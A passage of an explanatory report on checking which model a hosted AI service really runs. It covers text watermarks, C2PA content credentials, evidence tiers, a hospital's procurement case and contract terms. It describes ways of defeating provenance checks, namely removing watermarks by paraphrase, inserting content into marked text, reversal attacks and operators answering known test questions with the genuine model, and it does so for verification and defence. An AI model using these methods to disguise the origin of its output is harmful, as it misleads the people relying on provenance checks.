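Raising the assurance level requires the operator's cooperation. The hospital's contract could require the operator, after a failed test, to hand over what an independent laboratory needs to rerun responses the operator has already signed. Rerunning them would give Tier 3 evidence for those responses. An operator can also cooperate before any dispute arises. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor prepares a secret statistical mark for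 each model in advance, and the operator adds it to the summaries of the model's reasoning that customers see.

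## Watermarks and content credentials on outputs

The auditor's mark on reasoning summaries is a kind of watermark, a pattern that software deliberately puts into an output so that someone can recognise it later. A content credential serves a similar purpose but is a signed record attached to a file. Both can stay with an output after it leaves the service, so a clinic that receives one of the hospital's summaries a year later might still be able to check where it came from.

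### How a text watermark works

Watermarking software adjusts the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a share γ of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. The favoured set changes at every position, so a reader notices nothing unusual. But when several words fit equally well, the model picks a favoured one more often than chance would predict.

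The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It works out the favoured set at each position and counts the tokens that fall in it. In unmarked text, each token has a chance γ of being one of them, so T tokens should include about γT. If the detector finds G, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where the part below the line is the typical random variation.

Suppose a summary has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. An unmarked text of that length should contain about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the detector finds 90, z is about 6.5, and fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. If heavy editing has cut the count to 60, z is about 1.6. Roughly 6% of unmarked texts score at least that high, so the detector should give no verdict.

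A short text can't score highly even if nobody has edited it. If 9 of 20 tokens are favoured, the same proportion as 90 of 200, z is only 2.1. Predictable text is also hard to mark, because the software can't steer the model toward a favoured word when only one word is right. A list of drug names copied from a patient's record would carry almost no mark.

Editing weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. In a scheme where the favoured set depends on the previous four tokens, a token counts as evidence only if it and those four are all unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The expected number of favoured tokens in the 200-token summary drops from 90 to about 60.

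Kirchenbauer and colleagues published this favoured-set scheme, known as KGW, in 2023. In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues described Google's SynthID, which uses the key to run a contest among candidate tokens instead of raising their scores. Later designs try to mark whole sentences, which should survive rewording better than individual tokens. *AliMark* (2026) presents one such design and compares it with eight earlier schemes, including KGW and SynthID.

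### What a detected mark proves

A high score shows that someone using that key marked the text. It doesn't show which model produced the text, because the same software can adjust the scores of any model. If the developer of Heron used one key for Heron 70B and Heron 8B, the hospital could not tell their summaries apart by the mark. If the operator held the key, it could mark the output of any model.

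A mark is more useful when the seller doesn't hold the key. A gateway that claims to resell a closed model can't easily put the developer's mark on answers from a cheap substitute. The mark would therefore be evidence that one of the developer's models produced the answers, though it might be the cheapest one.

Bergmann (2026) explains in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* that Anthropic's planned mark will support an inference about whether, and perhaps how much, someone used Claude to create a text. So a mark doesn't settle who wrote the text in the ordinary sense. If a doctor writes a letter and asks a model to tidy it up, the letter might carry some of the mark even though every judgement in it is the doctor's own.

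A text of unknown history may still be AI-generated even if no watermark is found in it, as Southern (2026) points out in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. The text may be too short for a watermark to be detected, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from a model that adds no watermark.

A missing watermark is stronger evidence that a gateway is serving a different model when the checker collects the answers directly from it. If the developer watermarks everything it sends through the gateway, and its detector catches 80% of unedited passages of a given length, the detector would miss all five passages from an honest gateway about once in 3,000 sets of five. This assumes that the misses are independent and that the gateway hasn't reworded the answers for some legitimate reason. The checker also needs access to the detector.

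### Text watermarks in use

Two of the largest developers committed to text watermarks in 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would generate watermarked text. On 5 October, OpenAI described its plans in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI already offers public tools that identify images and audio from its models, but is giving researchers access to the text detector first.

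Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI's API customers could already choose to have their text watermarked, and that watermarking of ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would follow within weeks. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

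OpenAI's detector misses one passage in five even if nobody has edited it. A 1% false-positive rate is also high for bulk screening, since 10,000 notes written entirely by people would produce about 100 flags.

### Paraphrase and forgery

In recent tests, paraphrasing, in which a person or another model rewords the text, damages watermarks the most. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined whether a court could rely on watermarks. Its detector found SynthID's watermark in 59 texts before paraphrasing and in one of them afterward. For KGW, the detector found the watermark in only 30% of marked texts before paraphrasing and in none afterward.

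The study also cites an earlier test in which SynthID's detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. The gap between one survivor in 59 and nearly half shows how much the result depends on text length, the strength of the rewriting and the detector's threshold, so a figure from one test can't predict whether the watermark in a particular summary will still be detected.

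Newer schemes also vary in how well they survive paraphrasing. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. After paraphrasing, its detector recognised 34.9% of watermarked texts from one such model and 57.0% from another, and it wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of texts without the watermark. *VOW* (2026) concluded that none of the schemes it evaluated remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

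In 2023, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any watermark can be removed by some attacker without noticeably degrading the output. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study mainly about images, audio and video, cites that proof in explaining why it largely leaves out text.

False positives matter more than misses when someone uses the mark to accuse a writer. The forensic study's detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts (5.4%). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, but even 3% is too high for a flag alone to support a finding of misconduct.

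A mark can also be genuine even though someone has altered the text since the model wrote it. *DualGuard* (2025) describes how someone can insert harmful content into marked text and leave the mark intact, so that a detector attributes the whole text to the model. Suppose someone adds a 20-token sentence containing a dangerous error to the end of the hospital's 200-token summary. About 95 of the 220 tokens are now favoured, and z falls only from 6.5 to 6.2, so the detector would still give a confident result for the altered summary.

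A signature over the text would break if anyone changed a single character, even to make a harmless correction. A watermark survives light editing, but because it tolerates changes, it can't show that any particular sentence came from the model.

### Marks in open-weight models

The schemes described so far run in the software that picks each token. With an open-weight model such as Heron, the operator controls that software and can leave the watermark out. A developer who wants the watermark to persist has to build it into the weights, so that the model gives the favoured tokens higher probability.

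Ordinary changes to the model then weaken the mark. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested such marks against fine-tuning meant to erase them and against changes users make for other reasons, such as quantizing the model or training it to follow instructions. It discusses how a mark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, the kind of output the hospital buys. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) offers a method that, when someone merges the fine-tuned model with another model, recovers some of the mark's strength lost in fine-tuning. In its tests, the merged model always had a more detectable mark than the fine-tuned model alone.

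A watermark in Heron's weights would give the hospital a modest extra check. Finding it would suggest that the weights came from Heron's developer. If the mark is missing, another model might have been substituted, the model might be a permitted 8-bit copy in which the mark has faded, or the summary might have allowed too few word choices for the mark to show.

### What a content credential contains

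The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC, publishes the main standard for signed records on media files. Each record, called a Content Credential or manifest, has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, such as how someone created or edited it. The claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature covers the claim.

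Every manifest must include an assertion about what happened to the file and a hash that binds the manifest to the file's contents. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the hash no longer matches. A manifest can also refer to ingredients, the other files or inputs used to make the file, along with any credentials they have. A viewer may then be able to trace an edited photograph back to the original.

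For AI-generated files, the manifest can label the source as a trained model. Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025), in *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a report from the European Broadcasting Union, add that it can name the software and the exact model that made the image. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* allows for a good deal more:

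- a link to the model's own credential, which can contain hashes of the weight files
- the prompt
- the components and security of the environment in which the model ran
- the time of creation

The model's credential can in turn list the base model and the dataset used for fine-tuning. It can describe an adapter either as a fine-tuned model or as a second model used alongside the base model. If a developer filled in all of these fields, a checker could follow signed records from an image to the weights and from the weights to the base model.

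Most of this is optional, and a valid credential may show only that some AI model made the image. C2PA also states that a credential does not establish whether the information in it is true. A successful check shows that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file, and that the signer's certificate traces back to an authority on a trusted list.

Content credentials suit text poorly. In July 2025, Hoffmann and colleagues listed images, video, audio and PDF files among the supported formats, with text formats such as web pages still in progress. Young and colleagues also mention Office documents. An operator could therefore deliver each of the hospital's summaries as a signed PDF, but if a nurse copied the text into the records system, the credential would not be copied with it.

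Images also lose their credentials easily. A screenshot doesn't copy the manifest, and some software drops it when saving or uploading a file. C2PA's *FAQs* acknowledge that people can remove credentials by accident or on purpose. A missing credential, like a missing watermark, therefore proves little about an image's origin. The remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere and put an invisible watermark in the image that links to it.

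### C2PA's two assurance levels

C2PA runs a conformance program that examines products before they can get certificates. It covers products that create credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates. The program opened in June 2025 with two levels of assurance for products. A month earlier, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a presentation had described four levels.

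To apply, a company describes its product's security architecture, including how it generates and stores signing keys and guards against misconfiguration and abuse. Two guides from SSL.com, which issues these certificates, explain how the levels differ. *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* covers where the key is kept, and *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* covers the evidence.

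| | Assurance Level 1 | Assurance Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | May be kept in software | Must be protected by dedicated hardware, such as a secure chip |
| Security evidence | More flexible requirements | Stricter controls, plus evidence about the product's current state |
| Products SSL.com's guide associates with it | Editing tools, cloud platforms, AI services | Cameras, phones and other recording devices |

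The guides differ on the last row, since the second suggests Level 1 for devices as well. A checker should therefore read the level from the certificate instead of guessing it from the type of product.

Google's Pixel 10 phone is an example of what Level 2 can involve, and *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the steps. A security chip in the phone generates the signing key and keeps it there. The phone then sends hardware-backed evidence to Google's certificate authority, which checks that the phone is genuine, that it started up with approved software, and that the request came from the registered camera app. The authority also checks how recent the phone's security updates are. It issues a certificate only after these checks. Each key signs one photograph, so nobody can use the key to link a person's pictures to each other.

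Lynch and Hanna work for Google, and Hanna co-chairs the C2PA task force behind the program. Google made the phone, the app and the certificate authority, so the evidence is less independent than the word "certificate" might suggest.

The certificate authority records the level in a custom field of the certificate, which uses the same X.509 format as website certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its design, but that a particular copy of the product may receive a certificate with a lower level. The level therefore reflects the state of the installation that made the signature. NIST similarly requires an identity provider to report the level that a login actually reached.

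This makes C2PA's scheme one of the few existing grades that a checker can read from the output itself. The checker would:

1. Confirm that the signature is valid and that the file's hash matches the manifest.
2. Confirm that the certificate comes from an authority on the official C2PA trust list.
3. Read the assurance level in the certificate.
4. Read the assertions to see whether they name a model or include a hash of its weights.

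The second step needs care with older files because C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under that list can still pass under the older trust model, but C2PA wants checking tools to distinguish them from files signed by products that went through the program.

The level indicates how confident a checker can be that the signed claims reflect what the product's maker intended the product to do. Like an Authentication Assurance Level (AAL) in NIST's guidelines, it depends heavily on where the key is kept. It doesn't grade how the model's name was established. If an AI service copies the wrong name from a settings file, a Level 2 product will sign it just as securely as it would the correct name.

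### Linking a signed record to a watermark

Young and colleagues examined which combinations of signed manifests, invisible watermarks and fingerprints justify telling the public where a file came from. The fingerprints are short codes calculated from a reduced version of an image, so that similar images produce the same or nearly the same code. They are different from behavioural fingerprints, which are used to recognise a model from its answers.

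The study assumed that the service creates and signs the file in a secure data centre and keeps a copy of the manifest. It listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might see after various attacks and errors. Twenty gave high confidence, and in all of these, either the file still has its manifest and the hashes match, or the manifest is missing but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

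In the second situation, the watermark is used to find the right record, and the hash then proves that the record belongs to this exact file. A watermark alone can't prove this because it is designed to survive changes to the file. If the watermark is present but the hash doesn't match, the file has probably been edited, and the study recommends against presenting such a result to the public as certain.

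Combining a watermark with a manifest helps most when a file has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a website also compresses or crops the image, the watermark may still lead to the record, but no longer with high confidence.

Fingerprints don't give high confidence because two different images can share a code, and an attacker can alter an image to change its code or make it match another image's. Someone has to compare each possible match by eye, which means storing at least a small copy of every image. According to the study, fingerprints are useful for investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence.

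Young and colleagues also expect the most capable attackers, such as state agencies, to defeat all three methods. Files made with open models won't carry a label if the user doesn't want one.

A signed record is less reliable if the signing happens on somebody's own computer, because the owner can usually replace or modify any program on it. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but on most computers it does much less to stop another program from using the key.

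The study rates data centres as more trustworthy because the people who run the service have good reason to run it properly. That is reasonable when the concern is an outsider forging a photograph. But the hospital is worried about the operator itself, so the study's high confidence doesn't apply to a claim about which model ran.

### Reversal attacks

A viewer can reach the wrong conclusion even when every signature is valid. Young and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "reversal" attacks, because they make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real.

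An attacker can discredit a real news photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool accurately records that AI modified the image, but a website may reduce this record to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", which makes the photograph look fake. If the website instead shows the original and marks the altered area, viewers can see that the change doesn't matter.

In the opposite scenario, an attacker removes the labels from an AI-generated picture and signs it with a stolen certificate as if a camera had taken it. A checking tool will reject the picture if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Otherwise the picture may pass. Showing the signer's assurance level might warn viewers about poorly protected keys, but in January 2026 there was no agreed guidance on how to display it.

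The same thing could happen with a model's name. Suppose Heron's developer also sells an image model, and a critic wants to show that it produces offensive pictures. The critic could draw one by hand, have the model adjust a corner of the sky, and publish the result with its valid credential. Everything in the credential would be accurate, including the model's name. To learn what the model contributed, a checker has to look at the list of actions and ingredients as well as the name.

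### The EU's marking duties

Developers are adding marks now largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. Providers must do this as far as is technically feasible, given the limits of each type of content and the state of the art.

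The EU changed the Act before this part took effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, reports that the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, and argues that their main effect was to gain time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

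The marking duty in the EU AI Act's transparency rules is in force (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Systems that were on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under this legal duty, operators must mark outputs as AI-generated but need not identify the model. An operator that swaps Heron 70B for Heron 8B therefore complies if it marks the outputs of both as AI-generated, and the hospital cannot detect the substitution from the mark.

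California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to identifying the model behind an output. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, while amendments were still under way, that it would require providers to embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the AI system's version and the date of creation. Even so, there would be only the provider's word that the version was correct.

### Where marks and credentials fall on the scale

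The tier depends on both the type of mark and who holds the key. The table applies to output claims, meaning claims that particular weights produced a particular text or image.

| Evidence | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark whose key the operator holds | Tier 0 | Tier 0 |
| Developer's watermark, when buying through a gateway | Tier 1 for "this developer's model" if the text is long and unedited; no evidence after paraphrasing | Tier 1 for the same limited claim; not proof that the image is unchanged |
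| Credential that only names a model, signed by the operator | Tier 0; limited to formats such as PDF | Tier 0 |
| Developer's credential that names a model, when buying through a gateway | Tier 1; same limit on formats | Tier 1 |
| Credential with a hash of the weights, signed by an identified party | Tier 2; same limit on formats | Tier 2 |
| Watermark that leads to a stored credential | Not covered by Microsoft's study | Tier of the recovered credential, if the file's hash matches |

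A watermark reaches Tier 1 at best because it is statistical and rarely identifies one specific set of weights. A credential reaches Tier 2 only if it identifies the exact weights. A signed API response that contains only a model name does not reach Tier 2 because it fails the same requirement.

A C2PA Level 2 certificate makes Tier 2 evidence harder for a thief to forge, but it can't raise the evidence to Tier 3, since the operator still decides what its product signs. C2PA's format can include hardware evidence about the environment in which the model ran, but a claim that reached Tier 3 this way would do so only because of the hardware attestation the credential contains.

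Neither method provides much evidence for a deployment claim, because a mark or record on one output does not show which model produced the next. An operator that uses a different model for some requests can also leave the record off those outputs. The hospital could close this gap by treating a summary without a valid credential as a failed delivery, just as it should reject responses that lack the attested environment's signature.

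A signed PDF would carry its credential wherever the file goes, whereas the signature on a signed API response usually stays in the hospital's logs. A specialist who receives the PDF from the hospital could check who signed it and which weights the signer named without asking for those logs.

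## Reaching a verdict from mixed evidence

A checker often has several kinds of evidence at once. The hospital might have a developer's signature on some files, a hardware report from March, a signed PDF and the results of fifty test questions, and still have to decide whether Heron 70B writes its summaries. Each cell in the table below gives the highest tier a method reaches when the checker applies it properly, followed by the party the checker still has to trust. A dash means the method gives little or no evidence for that claim.

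| Method | Artifact | Lineage | Deployment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name alone | Tier 0; claimant | Tier 0; claimant | Tier 0; claimant | Tier 0; claimant |
| Hashes published by the developer | Tier 1; the site that lists them | — | — | — |
| Developer's signature | Tier 3 if the checker holds the files; developer's key security | Tier 2; developer | — | — |
| Operator's signature over the weights' hash | Tier 2; operator | — | Tier 2; operator | Tier 2; operator |
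| Hardware attestation of the weights, neutral data centre | Tier 3; chip maker and data centre | — | Tier 3; chip maker and data centre | Tier 3 if the environment signs each response; same parties |
| Hardware attestation of the weights, operator's own building | Tier 2; operator | — | Tier 2; operator | Tier 2; operator |
| Zero-knowledge proof | — | Tier 3 for fine-tuning; whoever described the dataset | Tier 3 for a random sample; whoever links the commitment to the name | Tier 3; whoever links the commitment to the name |
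| Independent recomputation | — | Tier 3 if someone can repeat the derivation; supplier of the inputs | Tier 3 for a random sample; whoever reruns it | Tier 3; whoever reruns it |
| Behavioural test or comparison of weights | — | Tier 1; source of the reference | Tier 1; source of the reference | Tier 1; source of the reference |
| Developer's watermark | — | Tier 1 for distillation; holder of the detector | — | Tier 1 for "one of this developer's models"; holder of the detector |
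| Content credential with the weights' hash | — | Tier 2 if it links to the model's own record; developer | — | Tier 2; signer |

No method in the table reaches Tier 3 for all four claims, so a checker who needs strong proof of all four has to combine methods. Two rules apply when combining them.

### A chain is as strong as its weakest link

For example, someone might claim that Heron 70B wrote a particular summary. The developer's signature links the name "Heron 70B" to a hash. The hardware report links that hash to a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the protected environment. The environment's signature links the summary and its prompt to that public key.

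If the hardware report is missing, the hospital has valid signatures on the files and the text, but only the operator's word that the files produced the text. The whole claim is then at Tier 2 at best, however well the developer guards its key, because an operator that wants to cheat will do it at the easiest point.

The values that link the documents must also match. The hash in the report must equal the hash the developer signed, and the key in the report must be the one that signed the summary. A checker who finds all three documents valid but never compares these values has not verified the chain, because the documents could describe three different machines.

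Taking the lowest tier discards some information. A valid developer signature rules out a tampered download even if the operator's evidence is weak. The checker should therefore record a tier for each link as well as for the whole chain.

The lowest tier among the links is also only an upper limit on the assurance for the whole claim. Suppose the checker estimates that the three links have independent 1%, 2% and 5% chances of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 7.8%, compared with 5% for the weakest link alone.

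### When two pieces of evidence add up

Two pieces of evidence for the same claim strengthen each other only if they would not fail for the same reason. The gateway's test, for example, caught 80% of dishonest operators and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, in a market where 10% of operators are dishonest. Dishonest operators therefore pass 20% of the time and honest ones 95%, so an operator that passes has about a 2.3% chance of being dishonest. Passing a second test with the same error rates, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, lowers that chance to about 0.5%.

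An operator that recognises test questions and answers them with the genuine model will pass both tests. Neither pass is then evidence about which model answers other questions, so the figure should have stayed at 10%.

A practical way to apply the rule is to name the event that would make each piece of evidence misleading. An operator's signed response, content credential and signed contract are all misleading if the operator lies, so together they provide about as much assurance as one of them. An operator with physical access to a server can attack both its Intel processor and its NVIDIA GPU, so the reports from both chips can be misleading even though they have different manufacturers.

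A hardware report and a rerun of the request are a better pair. An operator that extracted a chip's key could forge the report, but the key wouldn't help it pass off Heron 8B's text as Heron 70B's when the hospital reran the request with the real Heron 70B weights.

NIST accepts two STRONG documents in place of one SUPERIOR document at IAL2, the middle level for proving a person's identity. This is reasonable because a forger usually has to get past two separate issuers. On the working scale for models, however, two Tier 1 results don't make a Tier 2 result, because the tiers describe which deceptions the evidence withstands. Ten behavioural tests can make a checker very confident that nobody mislabelled the model by accident, but all ten can still fail against an operator that anticipates them.

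### The hospital's case

The hospital needs Tier 2 for the artifact claim, Tier 1 for lineage and Tier 3 for deployment. For output claims it wants Tier 2 on every summary and a way to reach Tier 3 for any summary involved in an accident. It asks the reseller for:

1. the name of every operator that might handle its requests, and the location of the machines
2. the hashes of Heron's files, with the developer's signature on that exact release
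3. a hardware report that answers the hospital's nonce and covers the weights, precision, chat template and any adapters
4. a signature on each summary, made with a key that the report names
5. the seed, settings and full prompt of each summary, for as long as a patient could sue

While it waits, the hospital can screen the operators without anyone's permission. The test in *KBF* (2026), which looks for a model's repeatable mistakes, caught all 155 substitutions in its designers' trials and did not flag any of the honest controls. It also found that 7 of 28 endpoints on unofficial reseller services were inconsistent with the model they advertised. The test performed less well when Lu and colleagues tried it on honest operators, so the hospital should use the result only to decide which operators to question more closely.

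Suppose the reseller uses three operators. One has no protected machines, and another owns its building. The third rents protected machines from a large cloud company, but set them up to keep prompts private. Its report covers the startup software and GPU firmware but not the weights. The operator promises to add the weights next year, and until then it can sign summaries only with an ordinary key. The developer signs the 16-bit release but no 8-bit version.

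A buyer in late 2026 could hardly expect more, since few developers sign whole releases and attested services are mostly sold for privacy. The offer does not reach Tier 3 for deployment because only the operator's statement connects the summaries to the weights.

Heron's weights are public, so the hospital can fill the gap by rerunning a random sample of its signed summaries. At the end of each month it picks 299 of about 10,000 summaries, asks the operator for the records, and reruns them on a rented machine in a protected environment, so that no outside laboratory reads patients' notes. As before, 299 passes would put the substituted share below about 1%.

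| Claim | Tier needed | Tier reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 2 | 2 | Developer's signature, and the operator's signed statement that its copy matches |
| Lineage | 1 | 1 | Comparison with the weights of the stated base model |
| Deployment | 3 | 3 for the month as a whole | Monthly reruns of a random sample |
| Output | 2, or 3 after an accident | 2, or 3 for any summary the hospital reruns | Operator's signature and stored records |

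The main remaining gap is the delay in detection, since doctors could rely on a substituted model from June 1 until the reruns at the end of the month. The sample could also miss rare or subtle substitutions, so the prescribing software should keep checking allergies.

The hospital decides to buy only from the third operator for three months. It removes the 8-bit option from the contract because nobody it trusts has signed an 8-bit copy, and its software rejects any summary without a valid signature. It will review the decision when the hardware report covers the weights.

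This method would be unavailable if Heron's weights were secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes an alternative for models with secret weights. The provider records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and the client reruns chosen blocks inside protected hardware and compares the results. The provider still has to cooperate, and the client has to trust the protected hardware.

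### What contracts ask for in 2026

Almost everything the hospital obtained came from its contract. *From Models to Services* compares seven groups of standards and regulations and finds that none covers, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the contracted model.

The nearest thing to an official rule is a clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor must report any material change that weakens safeguards or degrades the model's performance or truthfulness within seven days. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time.

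Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, picks out the terms a private buyer might copy:

- The government's tests run on the system as its users receive it, which stops a contractor from offering a special copy for inspection.
- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give access to the successor alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
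- The contractor must supply a summary of its routing decisions, meaning which model handled what, to the extent that the system records them.

The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may come after the change has taken effect. The clause is also weaker when the contractor resells someone else's model, as the hospital's reseller does. Law Zava explains that if the upstream provider retires the model, the contractor need only pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor.

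The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors show compliance by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting written assurances from them and documenting their own checks. On the working scale, these measures provide Tier 0 evidence of which model is running, and the government's tests may add Tier 1 evidence.

An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a new service provider. The hospital would want the same term, because its verdict no longer holds if a new operator appears behind the reseller. Lawyers writing for the National Law Review go further, recommending that customers have the right to approve such subcontractors. A post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends naming the exact model identifier and version, and requiring the vendor to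 warn a named contact before the model under that identifier changes behaviour or is withdrawn.

Buyers elsewhere can start from published templates. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* page lists template terms from the EU, the Australian government and several professional groups, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail. The Oregon State Bar notes that the EU's terms are voluntary and have no legal force of their own. The Australian terms require sellers to monitor their own supply chains, but the law firm Mallesons doubts that sellers currently do this in a way an auditor could check.

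Brundage and colleagues want governments to write independent audits into procurement, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence. A smaller step that would help resellers' customers sooner is for developers to offer lightweight official endpoints where researchers could confirm a model's identity. Guan recalls that the study of unofficial "shadow" services ended by asking for these. None of these templates includes the two terms the hospital's case depended on: the right to choose summaries for rerunning after the operator had signed them, and the rule that a missing record counts as a failed check.

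### A letter that nobody will vouch for

Suppose a 300-word referral letter leaves out a penicillin allergy and a patient at another clinic is harmed. Someone pasted the letter into the clinic's records, so it has no letterhead or file history. The family's lawyer says Heron 70B wrote it. The hospital did not produce the letter, and no operator admits to producing it.

The lawyer cannot use the strongest methods because they all depend on something created along with the text. Pasting would have stripped any signature or credential, and nobody can obtain a hardware report or a proof for an unidentified computation. The lawyer has the weights but not the full context or the sampling seed, which *FlashProve-Next* notes are also needed to rerun a request.

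The lawyer's expert can still run Heron over the letter and calculate how probable each word was, but the result means little without the prompt. The patient's name and history will look improbable under any model that hasn't seen the notes, while the stock phrases of a referral letter will look probable under Heron, its relatives and most of its competitors. Fingerprint tests don't apply because they require sending chosen questions to a live service.

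The remaining evidence is the style of the text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports on a classifier that tried to tell from ordinary passages which of nine providers had served them. It was right 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. So even if the lawyer could show that Heron wrote the letter, the text would be unlikely to reveal which operator had run the model.

Telling different models apart is easier than telling providers apart, but a long list of suspects cancels much of the gain. Imagine a classifier that recognises 90% of Heron's letters and wrongly attributes 5% of everyone else's to Heron. If the letter could equally well have come from any of 100 models and people, the chance that Heron wrote it after a positive result is

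0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

A second classifier might not help much, because a doctor's edits to the letter or a prompt asking for a particular style could mislead both.

Ruling Heron out can be much easier. If the clinic has a backup that contains the letter and dates from before Heron's release, the claim is false and no statistics are needed. Otherwise the fair verdict is that the letter is consistent with Heron 70B and with many other authors, which is Tier 1 at most and far too weak to support a lawsuit. A log on the clinic's server or an operator's signed record that matches the letter could raise the tier, but more analysis of the same 300 words can't.

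### How long a verdict lasts

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. They combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, reviews after major events, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast.

The hospital could sensibly verify the signature on every summary, request a fresh hardware report daily and whenever a machine restarts, check for revoked certificates at the same time, and rerun a sample monthly. The daily interval is a judgement based on NIST's 24-hour limit on logins at its middle level. Some events should end a verdict immediately, and several of them also cast doubt on earlier verdicts.

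| Event | Verdicts affected | From when |
|---|---|---|
| The name now points to a new model version | Deployment and output; the hospital also needs a new trial | The switch; earlier verdicts stand |
| The reseller adds an operator | Deployment, for requests sent there | The first such request |
| Someone steals the developer's signing key | Artifact, for files whose signing date nobody can establish | The earliest possible theft |
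| A chip flaw exposes attestation keys | Deployment and output, where they rest on that chip's reports | The earliest possible use of the flaw |
| The checking program turns out to have a bug | Every verdict that relied on it | Its first use |

The third and fourth rows apply retroactively because a key may have leaked long before anyone announced it. A public signing log limits the damage from a stolen developer key by showing which releases came before the theft. After someone discovers a chip flaw, the hospital can restore its verdict on an old summary by rerunning the generation, as long as the operator kept the prompt, seed and settings.

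Retirements announced in advance are easier to handle. Law Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that one dated Claude model would retire on 30 November. A hospital that depended on that model would have had to repeat its trial and write a new claim within 61 days.

### Recording which method was used

NIST allows several ways of verifying a person at IAL2. A provider that offers more than one must record which it used and make this available to relying parties. If it used the route without automated biometrics, it must also record whether it relied on a posted code or on a person comparing faces. The level is the same either way, but a relative who opens the mail could get around the posted code and not the face comparison.

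A verdict about a model needs to record the type of evidence behind it as well as the tier. Two services may both reach Tier 3, one through hardware reports and the other through zero-knowledge proofs. If researchers later break the security of the chip that produces the hardware reports, a hospital using both services has to downgrade only the first. It can't tell which service that is if its file lists only "Tier 3" for each.

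The hospital's record for June might read: "The deployment claim is that Heron 70B version 2 was running in 16-bit with no added instructions. Rerunning 299 randomly chosen summaries supports the claim at Tier 3 for 1–30 June. This verdict assumes that the hospital's own rerun and the developer's signature on the reference copy can be trusted. It lapses if the version, operator or settings change." With this record, the hospital should keep the hashes, the version of the checking software, the threshold for a mismatch and the raw results, so that someone else can repeat the check.

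### When a check fails

The right response depends on the kind of failure. If a valid hardware report contains the hash of Heron 8B, the machine loaded the wrong files, possibly by mistake. If a summary arrives unsigned, the hospital can reject it without asking why. If a statistical test flags the service, that shows only that the service's answers differ from the reference, and settings chosen in good faith can cause that.

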